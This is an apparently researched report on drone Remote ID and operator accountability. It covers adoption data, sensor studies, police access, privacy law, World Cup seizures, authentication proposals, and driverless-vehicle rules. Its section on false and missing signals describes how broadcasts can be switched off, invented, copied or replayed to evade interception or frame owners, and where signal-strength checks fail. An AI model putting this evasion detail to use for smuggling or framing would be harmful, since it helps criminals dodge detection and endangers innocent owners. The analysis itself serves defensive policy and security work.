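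Dropping the network version of Remote ID made operators harder to trace after an incident. A service provider could have kept a log for investigators to search, whereas a local broadcast leaves a record only if a nearby receiver captures it. If a drone hovers outside a bedroom window and is gone when the police arrive 20 minutes later, they have no identifier to look up unless someone nearby was recording the broadcast.

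Under Regulations 2019/945 and 2019/947, the European Union has required a similar local broadcast since 2024 from most drones sold with a European class marking, apart from the lightest. The broadcast includes the drone's serial number and the operator's registration number, which refers directly to the person or company responsible. It also gives the pilot's position or, if that is not available, the take-off point. Regulation 2021/664 also requires identification over a network in designated zones of managed airspace called U-space.

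### How many owners have declared the equipment

The best public figures on Remote ID adoption come from A50, a study Wallace and colleagues did for the FAA through ASSURE, a university research alliance. The report's cover is dated March 2025, but the FAA supplied the adoption figures that April.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
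| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |

Operators were legally required to comply from September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for flying areas. More than a year after enforcement began, six in ten registrations still listed no Remote ID. About a fifth of those that did list it relied on a module, which does not show the operator's current location.

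These figures count declared equipment, not flights. They may understate how many drones broadcast, because an owner can buy a drone with built-in Remote ID and never add its serial number to the register. Wallace and colleagues think it highly likely that registrations lag behind the equipment in use, since most of the operators they detected favoured newer models with built-in Remote ID. A drone with an unlisted serial number still broadcasts its operator's location, but the number can't be matched to a name in the register. The figures could also overstate compliance, because an owner can declare a module and then fly without it. Some owners without equipment comply by flying only in recognised areas, and people who never registered don't appear in either total.

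### What the sensors heard

Wallace and colleagues placed seven receivers at five locations, four in Indiana and one in Florida. Between November 2023 and November 2024 they recorded about 1,500 different drones and more than 6,300 flights. The receivers could detect only drones that were broadcasting Remote ID, so the data omit drones that had no signal or whose signal had been disabled. A convincing false broadcast would have counted as a flight. The study therefore can't establish what share of operators comply or how many deliberately evade the rule.

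Even compliant drones were hard to detect from far away. Two-thirds of all messages came from within one mile of a receiver, and each additional mile contributed only about 5%. If drones and reception had been uniform across the area, the ring between one and two miles would have produced three times as many messages as the first mile, because it covers three times the area. The receivers' supplier estimates a range of about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside. The study didn't test this by flying a known drone at a known distance, so the message counts reflect where people flew as well as how far the signal carried. Still, a city would need many receivers for continuous coverage.

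Most of the recorded flights lasted less than five minutes, so an officer who has to drive to the scene will often arrive after the drone has landed and stopped broadcasting.

The researchers also looked for flights in places where drones need permission or are banned. Near airports, they compared flights with approvals from LAANC, the FAA's automated system for authorising drones in controlled airspace. They matched 179 of 335 flights to an approval at Daytona Beach and 121 of 376 at Terre Haute. The unmatched flights were not necessarily illegal, because some operators hold other kinds of authorisation that the researchers could not see. Altitude is slightly stronger evidence of violations. At Terre Haute, 99 of the 376 flights went above the ceiling for their part of the airport map, some by hundreds of feet.

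In July 2024 the FAA closed the airspace over part of Indianapolis for a VIP visit. The receivers picked up two drones flying there during the closure. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one belonged to the police, because it had a clear view of the protected site. The other had a poor view and took off about two blocks away, and they doubted that it was part of the security operation. At Terre Haute they recorded a flight that began at a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and continued over the county jail. They called it suspect but could not check whether anyone had authorised it.

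The drone that flew over the prison was broadcasting Remote ID. Its operator may have been unaware of the restriction, had permission, or been smuggling without knowing or caring about the signal. The recording narrows down where to look but doesn't show the operator's intent.

One evening in February 2024, a DJI Mini 3, a drone weighing about 249 grams, hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at roughly 658 feet and fell to the ground in 8.3 seconds. Wallace and colleagues used only its recorded Remote ID broadcasts to determine the flight path, the model, the moment the drone entered emergency mode and the operator's approximate position two blocks away. They concluded that it had probably been trying to fly home automatically. These records would have given an investigator an excellent start, but they existed only because the researchers had installed a receiver nearby.

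### A lost barrier for careless operators

For years DJI, whose drones dominated the A50 sample, used geofencing, software that restricted or blocked flights in certain areas. This kept many careless operators within some of the rules even if they did not know them. In January 2025, after the study's sampling had ended, DJI replaced these restrictions in the United States with on-screen warnings that operators can dismiss and continue flying.

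Wallace and colleagues expect more incursions around airports, prisons and other protected sites now that Congress and the FAA can no longer rely on manufacturers to block many of these flights. Their prediction is plausible, but their data can't test it. Unlike flight blocking, Remote ID affects careless operators only if someone is listening for the signal or if it occurs to them before take-off that they could be traced. Its deterrent effect therefore matters more for careless misuse than it did before.

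### What the police could do with an identifier

GAO conducted its audit from July 2022 to June 2024. It interviewed federal officials and 23 law enforcement and drone industry groups, which it chose for their involvement in FAA committees and on the recommendation of others in the field. The sample does not represent American police, and a random sample might well have known even less about drones.

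The state, local and tribal police GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had given them videos and a playbook on drone incidents, but nothing on Remote ID. One local agency thought Remote ID could help its work but did not know how to use it. A large metropolitan department had expected direct access to owners' details once the rule took effect, but had none.

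To get a name from a drone's identifier, an officer had to ask one of the FAA's law enforcement assistance agents. The FAA had 25 of these agents nationwide in January 2024, and they also handled matters such as drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this arrangement said the delay would significantly slow their response. The FAA was preparing to give some 6,000 inspectors and technicians access to the database as well, but officers still would not have received names in real time.

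Work on a faster system had stalled. The FAA was building an interface to its register, and the Department of Homeland Security was supposed to build the app officers would use to access it. FAA officials said they couldn't begin testing without an app to connect. Homeland Security had no planning documents for one, and the two agencies had no coordinated timetable.

A 48-hour wait for the operator's name matters less while the drone is still flying, because an officer can use the position in the broadcast, which is public and can be received on a phone. But the officer has to know that the signal exists, carry something that can read it and be close enough during a flight that may last five minutes. The audit suggests that in 2024 many departments did not know the signal existed. The register matters more once the operator has gone home, when a two-day wait may be acceptable for a noise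 complaint but not for a suspected attack.

GAO made four recommendations, and its page on GAO's *Drones* (2024) records their status up to May 2026.

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| FAA should develop resources to help police use Remote ID | Implemented |
| FAA should plan and schedule its lookup interface | Implemented |
| Homeland Security should plan and schedule its app | Open |
| FAA should find a way to provide live, networked drone data | Open |

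GAO closed the first recommendation after the FAA showed that its staff had briefed police at a conference in Virginia in March 2026 and demonstrated an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby, though a conference session reaches only a small part of the country's police. The interface in the second recommendation now exists. It is called DiSCVR, and parts of Homeland Security can use it to retrieve registration details and flight authorisations. The Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access. Homeland Security had estimated that it would finish work on the third by August 2025. For the fourth, the FAA is relying on its forthcoming rule for long-distance flights, known in draft as Part 108.

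### The privacy objection

Anyone nearby can use the Remote ID broadcast that leads police to an operator. A hobbyist who flies from the back garden broadcasts the position of the house to every phone in range, and a neighbour can work out who lives there without the FAA's register. Launches from residential areas are common. When Wallace and colleagues compared launch positions around Indianapolis with zoning maps, low-density housing was the largest single category, at 16.8%, and two types of medium-density housing added another 14%.

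Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot and retailer, challenged the rule in court. He argued that constant location tracking amounted to a warrantless search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the challenge. The judges reasoned that people almost always fly drones in public, where others can see them, and that operators cannot reasonably expect to keep their own location or the drone's secret while it is in the air. They also counted in the rule's favor that the message contains no name and that the FAA keeps the matching records private.

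The court did not decide whether police could lawfully use the signals to follow operators continuously or to locate someone inside a home. Brennan had raised both possibilities, but the judges held that he had not shown that either had happened to him or was about to. An operator with such evidence could bring a new case.

Two later developments make such a case easier to imagine. In September 2023 the FAA widened the purposes for which it may share registration details. According to GAO, the earlier policy covered information relevant to the FAA's own enforcement, while the new one covers investigations of any potential violation of law. The A50 receivers also showed that a small team can record months of flights, including where each operator stood. The same recordings would fix the weakness in tracing drones to their operators that resulted from dropping the network version of Remote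 ID. A denser network of receivers would therefore make Remote ID more useful against misuse, but it would also strengthen the privacy objection.

### Seizures at the 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup produced the largest recent set of cases in which American authorities found drone operators. On match days the FAA banned unauthorised drones within three nautical miles of each stadium, up to 3,000 feet, and set smaller restricted zones around fan gatherings. The FBI stationed teams at the stadiums to detect and disable intruding drones (Shepardson, 2026, *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*).

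The World Cup began on 11 June. Authorities had seized more than 300 drones by 24 June, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026), and more than 500 by 2 July, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). The total exceeded 700 by 16 July. Putman (2026), in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the zones over the whole event. By these rounded figures, authorities seized somewhat fewer than half of the detected drones. Some of the others may have turned back or escaped.

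Public records do not establish whether Remote ID located these operators. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Shepardson that the seizures show the government "can actually identify the users", but the article does not explain how. In Los Angeles, where the FBI seized 59 drones, officials declined to describe their tracking methods in detail. They said only that agents had quickly located pilots on the ground, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026).

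Remote ID could have produced that result, because a standard broadcast gives the control station's location. Justice and Homeland Security officials had told GAO that they knew how to use it to track operators at a major sporting event, and Homeland Security regards it as a key part of its counter-drone technology. But officers can also find a pilot by tracing the radio link between the controller and the drone, or by seeing somebody holding a controller. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, which had opted out of direct access to the FAA's register, so its agents may have relied on locations or asked another agency for names.

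Conditions for enforcement were also unusually good at the event, because trained federal teams with authority to intervene were waiting at known places and times. Even if Remote ID contributed to most of the seizures, a town with one patrol car and no Remote ID receiver could not expect similar results.

Most operators faced a modest penalty. The Los Angeles pilots received citations and surrendered drones worth between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. By 26 June federal prosecutors had charged four people and the FBI had seized more than 400 drones, according to WRGA's *Feds charge four as World Cup drone crackdown tops 400 seizures* (2026). That is about one prosecution for every hundred seizures. Losing a drone on the spot is a quick and fairly certain penalty, the kind that deterrence researchers favour. But seizures continued for weeks despite news coverage and a maximum fine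 of $100,000, which suggests that many owners had not heard of the ban or did not expect to be found. The FBI later displayed the confiscated drones at a press conference, hoping that owners would learn the restrictions before the next large event.

### Who gets caught

Most people in recent cases seem to have wanted pictures or an enjoyable flight. Scripps News reports that one of those charged during the World Cup was a 26-year-old man in Houston trying to film a church. In September 2026 a 50-year-old man pleaded guilty to flying inside a runway exclusion zone at Charlotte's airport. He had launched from a public park between two runways where people go to watch planes. The local US attorney responded by urging operators to learn the restrictions (Ryan, 2026, *Drone Pilot Pleads Guilty To Flying Near Charlotte Airport*), which is advice for careless people rather than saboteurs.

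Other cases are harder to classify. FOX 35 Orlando's *Chinese tourist charged after allegedly flying drone in restricted airspace* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged a tourist who allegedly ignored the flight ban around Kennedy Space Center and filmed NASA facilities. Filming a launch site could be sightseeing or reconnaissance. Rowe's *Dallas man faces 8 years in prison for unauthorized airport drone flights* (2026) reports that a 24-year-old man in Dallas faces up to eight years in prison over repeated flights near the city's two main airports. Repetition makes ignorance a weaker excuse, but it does not show that he intended harm. If the allegations are true, the chance of being traced did not deter him after the first flight.

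Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025) describes how a woman in Rockingham County, Virginia, pursued a case that led to the conviction of a person who had used a drone to stalk her. In a stalking case, unlike an anonymous flight over a stadium, the victim may already suspect who is responsible. A recorded Remote ID broadcast could then serve as evidence against that suspect, even if the police did not need it to identify them.

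None of the published accounts of these cases credits Remote ID with locating the operator. The Charlotte pilot was standing in a public viewing area at an airport, where a witness could have pointed him out. The FBI and the Federal Air Marshal Service investigated that flight, but Ryan does not report how they identified him. Court files may show how investigators found some defendants, and a systematic review of them would be an inexpensive way to learn how often the broadcast helps investigators find operators.

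The cases suggest that authorities mostly catch careless operators. This could happen even if malicious operators were no more likely to escape. If only one unauthorised flight in a hundred were malicious, a method that caught everyone equally well would still find 99 careless operators for each malicious one. A stronger reason to expect malicious operators to escape more often is that Remote ID relies on a broadcast from the drone. A smuggler who has planned the flight has a strong reason to disable it, whereas a hobbyist filming a church has none and may not know that the broadcast exists.

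## False and missing Remote ID signals

A smuggler can switch off a drone's broadcast, or leave it on and send false information. An ordinary receiver can't tell a false message from a true one. The American rule does not require drones to authenticate their messages, that is, to prove who sent them and that nobody has altered them. ASTM F3411, the technical standard for the broadcasts, makes authentication optional. According to *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025), the method the standard outlines works only while the observer can reach an online verification service.

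F3411 reserves space in the message for a signature but does not fully define how to make one. An observer therefore can't confirm that a message came from the drone overhead rather than from a nearby laptop or smartphone (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, 2024, *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*). Japan is an exception because it requires authentication under its own scheme.

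The position in the message is no more trustworthy than the identifier. The drone takes it from its own satellite fix, and nothing in the message proves that the radio signal came from that place. Free software can already broadcast arbitrary positions from cheap hardware, according to *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues, 2026).

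### Silence, invention, copying and replay

| Failure | What a receiver displays | What it achieves for a malicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| No broadcast | Nothing | Police get no identifier and no operator position |
| Invented identity | A drone that looks compliant | A search of the register leads to nobody |
| Copied identity | A drone that belongs to someone else | A search of the register leads to an innocent owner |
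| Replayed messages | A real drone's earlier flight, as if it were happening now | An innocent operator seems to be breaking the law |

Careless operators often cause the first failure, because they may not know that their drone is not broadcasting. The other three are usually deliberate, although faulty software can also produce an identifier that matches nothing in the register.

A false Remote ID signal can be more useful to a smuggler than no signal. Veara and colleagues describe a drone carrying contraband towards a prison while broadcasting an invented or copied identifier. The flight appears compliant on the guards' equipment, which may delay or prevent interception.

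An attacker can replay a Remote ID signal without flying a drone. In another scenario from Veara and colleagues, an attacker records the signal from a legitimate flight and rebroadcasts it near a stadium during a flight ban, so that a registered operator seems to be flying there illegally. The operator would then have to show that the drone was somewhere else or not flying. Replays in several places at once could also draw police away from a real incident. Veara and colleagues do not report that anyone has been framed with a replay, and it is unclear how often this happens, if at all.

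### Drones that never broadcast

Registration records offer some evidence of drones that don't broadcast Remote ID. In December 2025 the drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht searched the FAA's N-number register, which is separate from the online system that most drone owners use. He found 7,459 drones from DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos, which all make crop-spraying models.

The serial number of a drone with built-in Remote ID begins with a code for its manufacturer. Rupprecht compared the registered serial numbers with the codes in the FAA's list of accepted equipment, and 4,630 did not match. Of these, 18 began with the code of a company that makes add-on modules. Rupprecht Law says the remaining 4,612, or 62% of the total, appear non-compliant.

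Like the FAA's adoption figures, this count is based on registration records, not broadcast signals. A drone whose owner registered the airframe's serial number instead of the Remote ID number could still be broadcasting normally. EA Vision was not on the FAA's list, so its drones could pass only if the owner had registered a module. Rupprecht chose the four manufacturers because he deals with them daily, and they don't represent American drones in general.

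Still, fewer than one in 200 of the drones that seemed to need a module had one on record, so leaving the repair to owners does not seem to work. Rupprecht thinks many operators don't know about the problem and assume the manufacturer took care of it, which would make this careless misuse. He suggests that the FAA withhold approval from a model until it has built-in Remote ID.

Some manufacturers have failed to meet Remote ID requirements, according to SkySafe's *Drone Manufacturers Fail FAA Remote ID Requirements* (2024). SkySafe runs a network of drone-tracking sensors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the broadcasts are unreliable. It recorded broadcasts from several brands' systems under controlled conditions and compared them with signals from its network. Only Skydio received a fully positive result. The EXO X7 Ranger Plus was on the FAA's list of compliant drones but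 emitted no Remote ID signal. SwellPro and Yuneec drones had no built-in Remote ID, and some older Parrot and Autel models let the pilot switch it off in the app.

Other drones broadcast incorrect signals. Over 30 days, 43% of the Parrot drones that SkySafe's network picked up used an identifier in the wrong format. A quarter of the Autel drones had an invalid character in their serial number, and when a SkySafe employee tried to register one, the FAA's website rejected it. Some Autel drones also reported their height as a negative number. These results date from March 2024, and manufacturers may have fixed the faults since, but they show that an incorrect signal does not always mean the pilot is being dishonest.

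### TBRD and its delayed keys

Veara and colleagues, at Northeastern University, designed TBRD to let a receiver check who sent a message without requiring much computing power on the drone. It uses message authentication codes, which are short strings computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can check a code but can also forge one, so TBRD keeps each key secret until the drone has finished using it and then makes it public. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites use the same underlying method, called TESLA.

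The keys come from a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. TBRD works as follows:

1. Before the flight, secure hardware in the operator's phone picks a random key, Kₙ. It hashes Kₙ to get Kₙ₋₁, hashes that to get Kₙ₋₂, and continues down to K₀.
2. The phone sends K₀ to a trusted server along with the identifiers of the drone and its operator, and loads the keys for the flight onto the drone. The server also records when the flight starts.
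3. The drone uses the keys in the opposite order, one per second. In the third second it broadcasts message 3, a code computed with K₃, and the previous key, K₂.
4. In the fourth second the drone releases K₃. The receiver has stored message 3 and now recomputes its code. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the message.
5. The receiver hashes K₃ to get K₂, then K₁, then K₀, and compares the result with the server's copy. It also uses the start time to confirm that message 3 arrived before K₃ was due for release.

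An eavesdropper who picks up K₃ can't work out K₄, because that would mean reversing the hash. If the receiver misses a broadcast, it can recover the missing key by hashing a later one, so a lost message only delays the check. The receiver can also store the messages it receives and contact the server later. A replay fails because each message carries a counter and the server has a record of when the flight took place.

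Veara and colleagues compared TBRD's computing time and added data with those of a digital signature, which the drone makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public one. On a small circuit board of a type common in Remote ID modules, computing the authentication code took about 10 milliseconds and the signature 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for a drone that must broadcast every second. TBRD added 68 bytes to each broadcast, about half of the signature's 139. However, they had chosen an unusually large signature to match the theoretical strength of their codes, and a smaller one would narrow the gap.

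They also simulated four drones crossing a 40-metre square and using Remote ID to avoid each other. Five fake drones diverted all four from their paths. With TBRD, the four drones ignored ten fakes because the attacker could not register a K₀ with the server. The simulation sent messages over a computer network, without the interference and delays of real radio.

The one-second delay makes little difference to an investigator, but a drone avoiding a collision may have to act on a message before it can check it. TBRD also depends on a trustworthy server and a secure phone. An attacker who extracts the phone's starting key can forge broadcasts for the whole flight. If the flight outlasts its supply of keys, the drone goes back to unauthenticated broadcasts.

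### DRIP: a signature and a pair of eyes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has developed a different solution, described by Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues (2023) in *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Architecture*. It derives the drone's identifier from its public key, so someone who copies the identifier can't sign new messages without the matching private key. The signature is 64 bytes long, slightly less than TBRD's 68 bytes of authentication data, so TBRD's size advantage depends on which signature it is compared with. Veara and colleagues did not time the DRIP signature.

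A DRIP drone also broadcasts a chain of endorsements, in which each authority vouches for the key of the one below it, down to the drone itself. A receiver that already holds the top authority's key can therefore check the drone's registration without an internet connection. In an example schedule by Wiethuechter and colleagues, the complete chain takes 136 seconds to arrive, which is long for a flight that may last less than five minutes. A receiver can shorten the wait by storing parts of the chain in advance.

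A signature alone doesn't stop replays, because a recorded message keeps its valid signature. DRIP therefore requires the drone to sign fresh information, such as its current position, at least every five seconds. The observer must compare that position with another source, for instance by looking at the drone. If a signed message puts the drone above a car park and the observer can see it there, the drone very probably holds the key, or its operator is working with someone who does. An unattended receiver needs a camera or radar for this comparison.

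Even a successful comparison can mislead. Card and colleagues mention that a large, dangerous drone could carry a small, harmless one, or just its transmitter, as a "false flag", in which case the signature and position would both be genuine.

TBRD and DRIP also both depend on wide adoption. As long as most legitimate drones send unsigned messages, a receiver can't treat an unsigned message as false, so an attacker can leave the signature out. Authentication becomes much more useful once regulators require it, as Japan does. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, find a significant gap between the fixes researchers have proposed for Remote ID and technology that is ready for use.

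### Testing a position by signal strength

An operator with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. To detect this, a receiver needs a measurement that depends on where the transmitter really is. Dickerson and colleagues use the strength of the received signal, which every Remote ID receiver already measures. They model it as

r = β − 10γ log₁₀ d + noise

where r is the received power in decibels and d is the distance to the drone. The term β mainly reflects how strongly the drone transmits, and γ describes how quickly the signal fades with distance.

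In the simulations γ is 2.34, so doubling the distance weakens the signal by about 7 decibels. If a drone broadcasts a position 200 metres from one receiver and 400 metres from another, the first should pick up a signal about 7 decibels stronger. If both record the same strength, the position may be false. But the simulated noise typically shifts a reading by 3.4 decibels, so one pair of readings is weak evidence and the test has to combine many.

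β and γ are unknown because the message does not include the drone's transmit power. The test therefore assumes the broadcast position is true and finds the values of β and γ that best fit the readings. It then measures how closely the remaining errors match the pattern that a shifted position would produce. The distribution of this measure is known exactly for drones that broadcast their true position, so the operator of the receivers can set the false-alarm rate in advance.

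Dickerson and colleagues simulated six receivers, in a ring with a radius of 600 metres, collecting 20 messages over 20 seconds from a drone whose broadcast position was wrong by 200 metres. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%, the test detected the falsification 67% of the time. No test could have exceeded 85% without information about the drone's power and the signal's fading. An older approach, which estimates the drone's position and measures its distance from the broadcast position, detected the falsification only 1% of the time, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

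Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, most alarms can concern honest pilots if false positions are rare. If one in 1,000 checked positions is wrong by 200 metres, about three in five alarms will concern an honest pilot. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look, but is too weak on its own to justify a penalty.

Larger falsifications are not always easier to detect. If the broadcast position is very far away, its distances to all the receivers are nearly equal, and the unknown values of β and γ can account for most of the evidence of falsification. In the worst direction, no test of this type could detect an outward falsification 90% of the time at the same false-alarm rate, however large the falsification. By Dickerson and colleagues' formulas, their test would catch about a quarter of the very distant falsifications and an ideal test would catch about 82%, so their description of such falsifications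 as undetectable is a little too strong.

Card and colleagues suggest treating a message as suspicious if its stated position is far from the receiver that picked it up, since the broadcasts don't travel far. This check would catch a drone whose stated position is in another city, but it might miss one whose position has been shifted outward by a kilometre.

Three receivers are never enough to verify a hovering drone, and a drone near the centre of the ring of receivers is hard to check because it is about equally far from all of them. Knowing the transmit power would increase the worst-case evidence about ninefold. Dickerson and colleagues suggest adding the power to the message, but an attacker could falsify that too, so the figure would have to come from a certified power level for each drone model.

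In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026) go further and use signal strength to estimate the transmitter's actual location. Their method needs at least four receivers and assumes the drone's identifier is genuine. Both teams tested their methods only in simulation and assumed that the drone transmits at constant power. Dickerson and colleagues leave attackers who vary the power to future work.

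### How to read a valid signal, a false one and none

A valid authenticated signal shows that a registered key produced the message. It gives the police a person to contact and usually a place to look, which is often enough to find a careless operator. But it does not show that the flight is harmless. The registered owner may be a stand-in who bought the drone for someone else. An operator can also programme the route and leave, so the police find nobody at the reported position even though it was accurate. Prison guards should therefore respond to an approaching drone the same way whether or not its signal is valid.

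When a signal is false, the police should look for the transmitter before they pursue the named owner. The cause may be a manufacturer's fault, like Autel's negative heights, or someone may have copied the owner's identity. Wiethuechter and colleagues propose the label "questionable" for a sender when some of its messages pass the checks and others fail. This mixture could mean that an impostor is broadcasting alongside the genuine drone, which would make the owner a victim.

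A missing signal has many innocent explanations. The drone may be light enough to be exempt, or its owner may never have heard of Remote ID. Someone else may be jamming the broadcast, which Card and colleagues consider trivially easy. The police also need radar, a camera or a witness to detect a drone that isn't broadcasting.

Compliance by honest pilots still helps, because it makes a missing signal more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar detects 1,000 drones over a season and one is a smuggler's, flying without a signal. If 60% of the honest drones are also silent, the police have 600 silent drones to consider. If only 5% are, the police have 51, and the smuggler's is about twelve times easier to find. This works only if signals are hard to fake. With a copied identity, the smuggler's drone would join the 949 drones the police had set aside because they were sending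 signals.

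## Driverless taxis and long-range drones: a responsible company instead of a person on the spot

A police officer who pulls over a driverless taxi for running a red light has no driver to fine, and a delivery drone several miles from its base has no operator nearby to approach. Lawmakers have responded by making a company responsible for the machine. The company has to stay in contact with it, keep records and be able to stop it, and a regulator can withdraw the company's permission to operate. This combines an accountability link with a weak form of presence, in which employees stand ready to help remotely.

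### A permit holder's duties in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the United States. A company that wants to run driverless cars commercially must first test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

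California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* then sets continuing duties, some of which began on 1 July 2026:

- The company must continuously monitor each driverless car and its communication link, using a redundant network.
- Staff who know the car's situation must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. An officer beside the car must be able to reach them just as quickly through a voice link.
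- Staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an officer move it, or move it as the officer directs.
- The company must direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes of an emergency message from officials.
- The car must record sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must preserve it for three years.

Most of these duties are meant for emergencies, such as a taxi blocking a fire engine, but they could also help against crime. An officer who sees a suspect leave in a driverless taxi can ask the company to stop it. However, the 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and somebody first has to notice that something is wrong.

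Article 3.8 does not require the company to verify who its passengers are. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, requires an account and a credit card, and its cars have cameras inside and out. The account is a limited identity check, because it shows whose details were used to pay for the ride but not who got in.

### Remote assistants and remote drivers

When a driverless taxi stops at a junction where traffic cones block its lane, a remote assistant can look at the camera images and tell the car that another lane is open, but the car still steers and brakes itself. A remote driver would steer it round the cones in real time. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the two jobs separately and sets different requirements for them, which also apply to commercial services.

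| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Gives the car information, advice or a new goal | Performs some or all of the driving in real time |
| Approval | Training and certification by the company | The same, plus a state permit in the person's own name |
| Driving record | Valid licence | Licence held for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
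| Can stop the car | Yes | Yes |

The stricter vetting of remote drivers makes sense, because a malicious or drunk one could crash the car directly. But a remote assistant is a worse witness than a taxi driver. A taxi driver is in the car for the whole trip and can refuse to carry someone holding a rifle, while an assistant may connect only when the car needs guidance about the road.

One assistant can also serve many cars, so remote staff who are adequate on an ordinary day can be too few when many cars need help at once. California sets no fixed ratio of assistants to cars, but asks the company to explain how it decides how many assistants it needs. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later explained that its cars had sent a surge of requests for confirmation, which delayed the replies.

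### How police cite a car with no driver

Since July 2026, a California officer who sees a car break a traffic law in autonomous mode can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. The officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
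3. The company forwards it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged that the car had put people in danger.

The notice must confirm that the automation was on and state the alleged violation, time, place and number plate. The DMV can then ask for the car's sensor data and video, which are much better evidence than an officer's memory of what a human driver did.

The rules attach no fine to a notice, but the DMV can enforce it through the permit by shrinking the fleet, cutting its hours or area, or suspending the permit. The department can also require a test driver or support worker to ride in the vehicle, which would restore the human presence that the permit had made unnecessary. If it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish, it can act immediately. The company can demand a hearing, but the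 restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The DMV took such a step on 17 November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and three of those five (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) are outside California. The ban was about safety, not criminal passengers, but it shows that a regulator can change one company's behaviour much faster than that of thousands of separate drivers.

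### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a potential driver on board, called a "user-in-charge", from journeys without one. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for things like insurance, and they must take over when the car signals them to. They therefore have to be fit to drive, so a drunk person could not lawfully take the role.

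If nobody on board is a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. A drunk passenger could lawfully ride in that car. On both kinds of journey, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the system drives. These companies commit a crime if they give the regulator false safety information or withhold information it needs. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle that has neither a driver nor licensed oversight, which would cover someone who sends a privately owned car out alone.

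Most of this was still a plan in late 2026. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that it would allow pilot taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme, and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no British court could yet have ruled on how responsibility passes between a user-in-charge and a company.

### Part 108 and the drone fleet

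American companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's sight currently need individual approval from the FAA. The agency's proposed Part 108 rule, published in August 2025, would make such flights routine. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) identifies emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics as the fields the rule could change most.

The proposal would move responsibility from an individual pilot to an organisation. Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor, who would answer for the safety and security of all its flights. The drones would largely fly themselves, while flight coordinators monitored them and intervened when necessary. Coordinators would therefore not need the pilot's certificate that commercial operators hold today. Smaller operations would need a permit, which limits fleet size, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate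 and come under closer FAA supervision. The Transportation Security Administration would vet supervisors, coordinators and some other staff for links to terrorism and serious crime.

This vetting checks the identities of insiders. It could stop a company from unknowingly putting a smuggler in charge of its drones, but it wouldn't stop a customer from handing over a sealed parcel of drugs. It also doesn't cover someone who builds a long-range drone and never applies for a permit.

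Part 108 drones would still have to broadcast Remote ID, but the operator's position would no longer lead an officer to the culprit. The control station may be an office miles from the drone, where the coordinator knows nothing about a parcel's contents. The drone's identifier would become more valuable, because it leads to a company that should know who ordered the flight.

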